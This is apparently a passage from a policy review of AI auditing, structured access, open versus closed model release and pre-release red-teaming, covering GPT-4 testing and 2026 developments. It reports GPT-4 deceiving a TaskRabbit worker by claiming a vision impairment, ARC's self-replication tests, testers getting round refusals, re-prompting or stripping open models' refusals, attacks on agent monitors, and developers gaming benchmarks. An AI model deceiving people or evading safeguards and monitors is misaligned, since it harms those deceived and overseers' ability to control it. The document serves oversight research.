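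Raji and colleagues want something similar for AI. Their board would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay, partly because experiments in other industries found that auditors report more accurately when the auditee does not pay them. They are less sure about requiring auditors to rotate. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays longer also understands the company better.

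Three of the four authors later returned to the idea with a larger group. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that PCAOB inspections improved audits, but calls the board "an imperfect model". In 2022 the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected. Some critics conclude that its penalties are too light, while accounting firms complain that it punishes technicalities. The 40% figure is only partly evidence against the board, because without inspections many of these faults would be unknown. Copying the board would be a large undertaking, since in 2022 alone it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 800 audits.

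Auditors may not welcome a single oversight board. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 73% of respondents wanted any government regulation of AI audits to be divided among agencies that know particular industries. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommended a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" in 2026.

#### Access through an intermediary

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Independent researchers had to collect data at their own legal risk. Even social scientists who cooperated with Facebook faced long delays and then received incomplete data with no guide to what it meant.

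Companies object that they have trade secrets to protect. Raji and colleagues answer that auditors do not need to know those secrets. In the face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency, companies run their software through an interface made for the purpose, which lets the agency measure how often the software makes mistakes without requiring companies to reveal how it works. Raji and colleagues would let an oversight board vet auditors and match their access to the question each is investigating.

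NIST had the independence and access to measure demographic differences, but its tests missed them until Gender Shades appeared. An intermediary can likewise give auditors the means to test for a problem without ensuring that anyone thinks to do so.

#### Accreditation for more than academics

Daniel Ho, one of Raji's co-authors, found that food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues therefore want training and accreditation for AI auditors. They prefer this to government licensing because licensing could reduce the supply of auditors. They also warn that very detailed standards can turn auditing into box-ticking.

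The proposals would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. Academics need findings new enough to publish, while a tenants' organisation may care more about whether a landlord's software has repeated a familiar fault. An accredited auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor could lose accreditation, which should give companies some reassurance. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes a similar case for including researchers and civil society in Europe's audit system.

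Accreditation was unpopular in the survey, where 75 of the 152 respondents ranked it last of 13 possible regulatory priorities. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommend that governments consider it anyway, but share the worry that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude the outsiders who have found many of the problems. That risk is real, since *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital, and a small campaign group would have trouble competing with accounting firms if accreditation were expensive.

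#### A register of results

Companies can suppress unfavorable audit results or misuse favorable ones. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" for every demographic group according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not cover how the company had obtained its photographs of people's faces, which was the subject of legal actions in several places.

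Raji and colleagues propose that every auditor file a report in a register, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants. Regulators could use the reports in enforcement, and other researchers could check the work. Over time, the register would also provide evidence for technical standards, as Gender Shades did for a standard on facial analysis. They also want audits to be repeated. After Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, audits found that it had not.

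A register would make audits harder to ignore, but it could not force a company to correct anything. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a later review by Birhane and others, which found that AI audits outside academia often led to significant sanctions. Its example is a fine that the British data protection regulator imposed on TikTok over the company's use of children's data. The regulator could punish the company directly, a power that most of the auditors in the 2022 survey lacked.

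### What carries over to language models

Raji and colleagues wrote mostly about the United States and about systems already in use, such as programs that rank job applicants. They barely mention language models. Their argument about independence is the easiest to apply to these models, because a company's reasons for wanting a favourable report do not depend on the kind of software it sells.

The advice about scope is harder to follow. An auditor can check tenant-screening software against housing law, but no single law covers a general-purpose model, so the advice suits the application audits in Mökander and colleagues' plan better than their model audits. Writing about AI in general, Guha and colleagues similarly think audits may suit separate tools for hiring or credit decisions, but expect difficulty with large platforms and systems that change continually. If every small update required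 a new audit, companies might put off useful repairs. Guha and colleagues suggest limiting audit requirements to particular uses or separate systems, which is practical but could leave the shared model underneath unexamined.

Incident reporting would work for many chatbot failures, since users can often recognise a harmful answer. It would help little before release, and would protect poorly against a rare disaster because the first report might arrive after the damage. Guha and colleagues still make adverse event reporting their first recommendation. They argue that companies may learn of new risks before the government does, and that a reporting system would require less expertise from officials than most other kinds of regulation.

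Access through an intermediary needs the most adaptation for language models. A face recognition test has a correct answer for each pair of photographs, so auditors can calculate an error rate from outputs alone. Many questions about language models have no such answer, and the public can already send prompts to many of these models. An intermediary would have to offer auditors more, such as unreleased models or the indirect white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. Companies also have some grounds for caution. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that people can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers. It adds that auditors need data and computing power to test a model thoroughly. Raji and colleagues discuss the data but not the computing power, which mattered less for the systems they had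 in mind.

### What the authors leave open

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective, since it comes from fields as different as accounting and food safety. It also mixes audits with government inspections. They reviewed the research on each feature separately, although one feature may depend on another. For example, they suggest that access might help only when the auditor is also independent.

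They also do not estimate what their system would cost. They cite a finding that public companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron, and warn that broad audits could be expensive for new firms.

They deliberately do not say whether legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation should create the system. This may not matter much for some parts, such as an incident database, which companies could set up together without a new law. It matters more for an oversight board, because a company that could leave whenever it disliked the board's choice of auditor would in effect still be choosing its own.

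## The case for controlled access instead of open release

Raji and colleagues wanted auditors to reach confidential systems through an intermediary, but what an outsider can examine depends first on how the developer releases the model. At the start of 2022, AI researchers were mostly debating which parts of their work to publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) asked instead how developers should arrange other people's access to a model. He proposed that they provide controlled interfaces instead of copies of the model, mainly to prevent misuse such as mass-produced disinformation, but these interfaces also limit what an auditor can see.

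### Information and tools

A trained model is information, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool, because a suitable computer can use the file to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Shevlane argues that a developer can let people use the tool without sharing the information. He compares this to a keycard that lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that print DNA to order. Customers of these laboratories get the DNA but not the printer, and the laboratory can refuse an order that might help someone make a bioweapon.

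Most advice on responsible publication assumed that a cautious developer would withhold part of the information. Shevlane thinks this works for facts but not for know-how. A hospital can disclose some facts about a patient and keep the rest private. But a weapon's blueprint or a model's weights have many uses, some good and some harmful, and no partial disclosure permits only the good ones, because anyone who receives enough to use the technology can use it for anything.

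In 2019, Microsoft researchers built a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies were often biased or offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked all replies, not just the offensive ones, and anyone who found substitute code online could still get them all.

In the same year, OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). OpenAI expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news. They did, but they were also worse in general, and people could retrain any version they had downloaded. Shevlane therefore counts GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

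He adds that a developer cannot take information back after discovering a harmful use, or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane's main example of structured access is GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers from 2020. Approved users sent it text through a web page or an API. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Because every request passed through OpenAI's servers, the company could see how people used the model and block those who broke the rules. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI also had commercial reasons for this arrangement.

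### Two sets of controls

Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. A developer can build some of them into the software, for instance by adding a second model that filters the first one's answers. Others are procedures, such as vetting customers or limiting how many requests each may send. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could keep the text and turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. The advantage of turning them away is that everybody else still gets a model with some medical knowledge.

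Companies that build products on the model can narrow its use further. Shevlane describes a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. Before passing on a user's question, the application inserts a few examples in which the chatbot answers mathematical questions but declines one about an American election. The model will probably continue the pattern. OpenAI can monitor the prompts, so it could in theory notice if the company later turned the product into a general chatbot.

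Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the use controls. Someone with a model's weights can train it further and restore an ability that the developer chose to leave out. Someone with the training code and data can delete the part that penalises unsafe behaviour and run the training again. Without the weights, code or data, people can still imitate a model by training a new one on its answers.

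Developers can apply both sets of controls to a copy on the user's own computer, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle". He lists three technical methods:

- The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releases that one, which is less suitable for further training.
- The developer adds weights that make no difference to the model's performance until somebody changes them, when its performance alters dramatically.
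- The developer encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key.

None of these methods lets the developer see how people use the model. But some products need a local copy. A self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on a constant internet connection.

A cloud service makes both kinds of control easier. Users have no copy to alter, and a limit on requests makes it harder to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The developer can change the rules or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also permit some modifications, for instance by checking what customers plan to do and then letting them train the model further through the interface.

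### A shared host, government standards and tests at arm's length

Shevlane does not want structured access to become an excuse for secrecy. He suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. The first option protects the developer better, but an auditor would have to trust the developer to run the program on the right model and return all the results.

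Many academic laboratories cannot afford to run a cloud service. Shevlane therefore proposes an organisation that would host models from many developers, which he calls a "GitHub for structured access" after the website where programmers share code. Its experts would apply common standards when deciding which abilities to offer and to whom.

Governments could also set such standards and require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Shevlane compares this to underage drinking laws, under which shops must refuse to sell alcohol to children but the government decides who counts as a child. He would also accept standards from independent civil society bodies.

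### The objection about power

Under structured access, a company with a commercial interest in its model decides who may use and study it. Solaiman raises the same concern about restricted access generally, and points out that even a content filter involves judgements about values. Researchers found, for example, that the filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion blocked mainly sexual images and let through violence and gore.

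Shevlane first replies that developers need not have the final say, because governments or a shared host could make the decisions. This answer is sound in principle, but it depends on institutions that did not exist when he wrote, and developers had no reason to wait for them.

His second reply is that giving everyone a technology does not necessarily spread power. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom and a power. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. Open release can even make collective rules impossible to enforce. The least powerful people also do not necessarily benefit most. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee who obtains workplace surveillance software cannot use it on the boss.

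The surveillance example is persuasive, but the argument is weaker for auditing. A university group or a tenants' organisation that downloads a model gains some power relative to the company that made it, because it can check the company's claims without asking permission.

### The case for open release

If a model's weights are public, the developer no longer chooses the auditor, the questions or the timetable. Everyone has white-box access, at least in principle, and critics cannot lose it by publishing embarrassing findings. Raji and colleagues' main complaint was that companies control their own audits. Open release removes much of that control without an oversight board.

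It also brings in people the developer would not have thought to invite. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, argues that a system is more likely to work badly for some groups when fewer perspectives inform its development. What counts as a harmful answer depends on language and culture, and large AI companies are concentrated in Western countries. Public testing can also reveal problems quickly. When Meta released a demo of its language model Galactica in 2022, users pointed out risks such as disinformation, and Meta withdrew the demo within three days. This supports wide access more than publishing weights, since people could find the faults through a web page.

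The developer of an open model cannot change or withdraw the copies that researchers already have. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mentions this among the benefits of open weights because it makes an open model a dependable base. An auditor can therefore repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model.

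Outside researchers can lose access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the order. Any outside study that relied on either model had to stop. Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

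Open release also lets other researchers confirm a finding on the same weights, look inside the model for its cause, and test whether further training removes it. AISI acknowledges that some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights. With closed models, outsiders have sometimes had to infer basic facts. For example, researchers at EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, used a testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API.

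These are strong arguments, and Shevlane concedes part of them when he hopes that better interfaces will "recover some of the benefits of the open-source approach". But when someone finds a fault in an open model, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot repair the copies that people already have. This permanence helps auditors repeat tests, but it is also why Shevlane objects to publishing dangerous models.

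### Between closed and open

Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a model along a gradient with six levels, drawn from systems announced between 2018 and 2022:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and sometimes no knowledge that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time, while the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 |
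| Hosted | Use through a simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

The more open a release is, the easier outside audits become and the harder it is to control misuse. Structured access fits best at the cloud level. A developer can also restrict hosted, cloud or downloadable access to selected people, though Solaiman warns that this is unreliable for downloads because researchers share files. Stable Diffusion's developers planned to offer the model through their own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

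The gradient shows that published weights give auditors only part of what they may want, since the training data may stay private. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, is much easier to investigate from start to finish, but such projects were unusual. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

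Solaiman does not recommend one level for every model. In a later paper, *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) question whether release is the right thing to measure and distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. They divide accessibility into three parts: the money and equipment needed to run the model, the technical skill needed to use it, and its usefulness for the task, which depends on factors such as the languages it covers and the quality of its documentation.

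They priced the processors needed to run two leading open-weight models of early 2025. To run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines, researchers needed at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 in total, even for a version that stored its numbers less precisely. The original version needed about $300,000 worth, and DeepSeek v3, from a Chinese company, needed $256,000 worth. These prices exclude servers and electricity. Renting processors is often easier, and smaller models can run on a personal computer, but only people who can pay for the computing can audit an open model. A closed model with a free website may be accessible to far more people, although it lets them examine much less of the model.

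### Open and restricted models in 2026

By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a few months. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The May analysis likens the difference in capability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is based on how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. By this measure, on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

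The choice of test affects the measured gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions. One possible reason is that some open models learned the public questions during training.

For the argument about misuse, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the average gap. In July AISI put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The leading open model in its tests, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus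 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so his higher figure does not prove that the gap widened after July.

AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In its tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Anyone with the weights can often remove refusals altogether. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

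The companies with the strongest closed models have adopted something close to Shevlane's scheme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity or the life sciences. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The safeguards give Anthropic much more precise control than OpenAI had with GPT-2, which it could make less dangerous only by making it worse at most things.

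OpenAI also reserves some abilities for selected users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, days after it delayed another model, Astra, whose hacking abilities had reached a critical level in testing. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to release Astra widely in September, it kept the most powerful of those abilities for a limited group of testers. By November, security teams could apply to use a specialised successor, which OpenAI introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

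These schemes vet people because a request alone may not show what the person intends. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which may come from someone who plans to repair the code or to attack it. Shevlane's argument for lending the tool therefore depends on the procedural controls as much as on the software. OpenAI describes its own system as based on identity and trust, and its models automatically refuse fewer requests from approved defenders.

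The safeguards on the public versions are also imperfect. Anthropic wrote in June that government and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that broadly defeated them, but that someone would probably find one in the future. Because Anthropic runs the model itself, it can respond to a successful attack by changing the safeguards for every user.

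Supporters of open models answer that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

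Outside researchers can examine open models as closely as their budgets allow, and what they learn may help them prepare for stronger ones. But they cannot get the weights of the most capable models, and a finding about GLM-5.3 does not establish how Claude or GPT-6 behaves. Anthropic's verification programmes have not solved this, since they are for security teams and life scientists who want to use the models in their work. By contrast, The Next Web reported in August that the White House's new voluntary review framework covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones, although developers cannot withdraw weights once they have published them.

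## The case for outside scrutiny from training to deployment

Controlled interfaces can let outsiders study a model while the developer keeps the weights, but someone must still decide what the outsiders should look for and when. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need open-ended investigation as well as compliance audits. They also argued that outsiders should start examining a model while the developer is still training it.

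External scrutiny includes audits, red-teaming and academic research by people the developer does not employ. Users, campaigners and lawmakers cannot make good decisions about a model if everything they know about it comes from the company that sells it. The company may hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also miss problems, because a language model has too many possible uses for one company to check and the company has some reason not to look very hard.

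By November 2023, outside testing already had official support through a new British taskforce and the voluntary commitments 15 companies had made to the White House. Anderljung and colleagues worried that badly designed scrutiny would miss the dangers while making people feel safer.

### The ASPIRE conditions

"Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs" sets six conditions for effective scrutiny: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise (ASPIRE). Most of these address failures behind the Enron scandal. Enron's auditors depended on the company and followed formulaic standards, and the committee that oversaw them lacked expertise and resources.

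Anderljung and colleagues adopt Raji and colleagues' argument that independence requires the developer to give up some control over the investigation. A developer that controls access to the model can in practice veto an investigation. This was still a problem in 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* noted that evaluations of frontier models are expensive and complex and often depend on privileged access, which makes independence harder to achieve.

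A searching attitude helps investigators guard against developers gaming their tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could similarly prepare a model for a familiar benchmark. Investigators should therefore try to "break" the model by provoking bad behaviour and to "stretch" it by finding the most it can do. Anderljung and colleagues think such investigators may have more in common with scientists than with auditors.

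The Boeing 737 MAX's certification was rushed to keep up with competitive delivery schedules, which contributed to two fatal crashes. To avoid a similar failure, investigators of language models need enough time and computing power, and enough pay to attract leading experts.

Proportionality means that riskier models get more scrutiny, so investigators do not spend scarce effort on harmless ones. Signs of risk include high capability, a novel design, use in fields such as medicine, and a large number of users. Nobody knows a model's capabilities before testing it, so regulators would start with a prediction based on earlier models and then adjust it. Anderljung and colleagues cite aviation, where changes to an existing aircraft get less scrutiny than a new design. This is an awkward precedent, because the 737 MAX was a new version of an old aircraft. Under a similar rule, an AI company would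 have a reason to present a new model as a minor update.

Investigators will overlook dangers in fields they do not know. Only a few government bodies may have people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) mostly favoured outside assessment, but several doubted that evaluation firms knew enough about such weapons.

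An investigator who sees only the finished product cannot tell what it would do if someone removed its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want investigators to be able to use the model as it was before safety training and to train it further. They accept that wider access makes leaks more likely, and suggest structured access as one way to limit that risk.

### What outsiders would do at each stage

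During development, investigators would study smaller models and the training data to predict what the planned model will be able to do. They would then test the model at intervals as it trains. If it is becoming more capable than the developer's safety measures can handle, the developer should change its plans. Thieves could steal a model before its release, so early results would also help the developer decide how much security the model needs. Investigators would also check whether the company is keeping its public promises about when it would stop.

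Before release, outside reviewers would imitate malicious users and attack the model's safeguards. They would also help the developer decide what to tell companies that plan to build on the model.

After release, users often find abilities that nobody had noticed, for instance by connecting the model to other software. Investigators would look for these abilities and for effects on society. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond by improving safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

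The most specific recommendation is at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before a frontier model's release, and longer as the risks grow. By comparison, new medicines and aircraft designs can go through several years of testing.

### Developers, researchers and auditors

Anderljung was also one of the authors of an earlier paper that divided the work more sharply. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a group that included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described three sources of evidence about a model:

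| Source | Who does the work | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | The developer's staff | Tests informed by close knowledge of the design and deeper access than an API allows |
| External research access | Outside researchers, probably through an API | Exploration, or tests of a particular property |
| External model audit | An independent auditor | A judgement, or evidence for one, on whether it is safe to train or release the model |

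Shevlane and colleagues write that there is no substitute for internal evaluation. They suggest that a developer could have a safety team separate from the people building the model, reporting directly to the company's leaders.

Researchers and auditors might run the same test, but only auditors have to relate the result to a decision. Anderljung and colleagues count both as external scrutiny, which brings in more people but makes it less clear who is responsible for giving the public a conclusion.

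Shevlane and colleagues also proposed expanding the role of auditors over time. They wanted governments to require audits of highly capable models and of developers' risk assessments. In a mature system, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. If a release turned out to have been clearly unsafe, an auditor could examine how the company decided to release it. They acknowledged that there were not yet enough auditors to do all this.

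### The first trial: GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. They used early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI chose the testers and admits that its choices probably influenced which risks they noticed, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

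In *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen people who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, for the Financial Times. One tester, a chemist, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, and the model suggested a possible chemical weapon and somewhere to have it made. Another found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. OpenAI used the testers' reports to retrain the model, and testers who worked on security saw its answers become considerably safer. Many of the testers considered the assessment rigorous, though some warned that testing should continue after release.

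Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who gave up his other work to test GPT-4, was much more critical in a podcast published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that many testers participated little and did not know how to use a language model well, and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. One version was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but he could get round its refusals within minutes. When he asked how well controlled the model had to be before release, OpenAI would not tell him. His account is one person's recollection of a two-month programme, and OpenAI kept improving the model for months afterwards.

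The recommended six months of serious outside scrutiny would have been a large increase on what GPT-4 received. Anderljung and colleagues write that GPT-4 received six months of evaluation before release, but the system card uses that figure for all of OpenAI's "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Murgia reports that the outside experts spent 10 to 40 hours each. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about a year's work for one person, although Labenz evidently did far more than his share.

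A rule that counted only months would be easy to satisfy, so a useful rule would also have to set a minimum amount of work. Members of OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, a pool of outside testers that the company can call on, can contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

Waiting also has a commercial cost. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a developer that held its model back for six months might find a comparable one already available to download. But forecasters OpenAI recruited predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the pressure on companies to race.

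### What ARC Evals could not establish

The best-documented part of the trial was the work of ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR. ARC Evals studied whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. To do this, a model would have to earn money to buy computing power, install and improve copies of itself, and change its approach when a plan failed.

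OpenAI gave ARC several early versions. ARC could not train them further and did not receive the final version before release. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run commands and delegate work to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

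That exchange shows that the model could deceive someone, but surviving on its own would take much more. ARC found the early versions ineffective at the task as a whole. OpenAI released the model even though the system card says that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own further training before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

ARC published its own account later, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents, each a language model with software that lets it act on a computer. One used the early GPT-4, two used the released version and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to setting up another language model on a rented server. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world.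 They also overrode the agents' refusals, because the study tested ability rather than willingness.

The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts, and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they considered easier than surviving alone, so they concluded that the agents were far from being able to do that. But the failures did not set an upper limit on what the models could do, because an agent with better software or further training might have done more.

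The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early one. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI had trained the model further to be more helpful and less harmful. The released model could also take in much more text at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training. The cause hardly matters to an outside evaluator, because either way a test of the early version understated what the product could do.

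ARC Evals described the work as a pilot study. Kinniment and colleagues said their tests could not give good assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody also ran tests during training. This is some of the best support for starting scrutiny early, because it comes from people who had tried to evaluate models without those earlier tests.

### Whether a rule can require curiosity

The GPT-4 exercise would have formally satisfied many possible rules, because OpenAI recruited dozens of qualified people, gave them access months before release and paid most of those Murgia interviewed about $100 an hour. But if Labenz is right, much of the group did not search very hard.

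Rules can reward people for searching for faults, even if they can't make them curious. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that several teams compete to find faults and earn more when they succeed. They also recommend legal protection from retaliation for investigators, and standards that name the dangers to look for without prescribing the method. These ideas are sensible, but a team paid for each fault may prefer to report 20 small ones rather than spend months looking for a serious one that might not exist.

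Regulators could also judge the effort from its records. Kinniment and colleagues published full transcripts of their agents' attempts, so other researchers can see where an agent got stuck and whether a better set-up might have helped. A regulator could require similar transcripts, in confidence if necessary, and a list of what the investigators lacked the time or permission to try.

The developer's influence over where testing starts is harder to remove. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that the company's teams set the first priorities for testing and that outsiders refine or expand them later. This saves time because the company knows its model best, but it may also lead outsiders to look first where the company has already looked.

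Outsiders can examine a developer's systems more thoroughly when the developer agrees to it. For example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Turning an investigation into a verdict

A regulator can act on a serious fault as soon as somebody finds one, for example by delaying the release. It is much harder to approve a model on the basis that a search found no serious faults, since another team might have found one. Approval requires an agreed limit and a test that shows whether the model is below it.

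In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's co-leader Beth Barnes says the first step is "actually having a clear red line". Evaluators can then set a warning threshold some distance below that line. They can also build the hardest test that a model would still pass before it became dangerous, and treat a pass as the warning. ARC's tasks for GPT-4 worked in roughly this way, so an exploratory study could still reach a clear conclusion about the agents it tested.

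Open-ended work can also supply material for later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says the company worked with more than 100 outside testers on a later model and turned the risks it identified into structured measurements. A regulator could set limits on measurements like these. In Shevlane and colleagues' terms, researchers would discover the problem and auditors would measure it in each new model. Auditors would have to keep some tests private, or developers could train models to pass them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

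A newly discovered danger will have no agreed limit at first, so somebody will have to judge it on incomplete evidence. Barnes also expects evaluations to provide much less safety once models can improve themselves or put far more effort into bringing out their own abilities than the evaluators could.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulators and the public may need more power over developers for even a clear verdict to change a decision. METR holds that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that carries a significant risk of global catastrophe. When ARC tested GPT-4, it had no power to delay the release until it had finished.

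## What the British and American government inquiries concluded

OpenAI invited ARC Evals to test GPT-4 but did not have to. Governments could make outside checks compulsory, and the British and American governments each held an inquiry into the subject. The British inquiry concluded that the state should help a private market for these checks grow. The American inquiry also called for more auditors, but it concluded that audits should be compulsory for some of the riskiest systems.

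### Britain's case for a market

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* on 8 December 2021. The CDEI was mainly concerned that organisations would be slow to use AI if they had no way of judging it. In a CDEI survey, more than a fifth of the organisations that planned to start using AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as an obstacle.

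CDEI wanted to prevent two opposite mistakes that buyers can make when they lack reliable information. A hospital might buy a faulty diagnostic program because the seller was persuasive, or turn down a good one because nobody could show that it worked. Somebody has to gather and judge evidence about the program, and somebody has to explain the result to the people who will act on it. An error rate may be enough for an engineer, but a hospital manager also needs to know whether that rate is acceptable for the hospital's patients.

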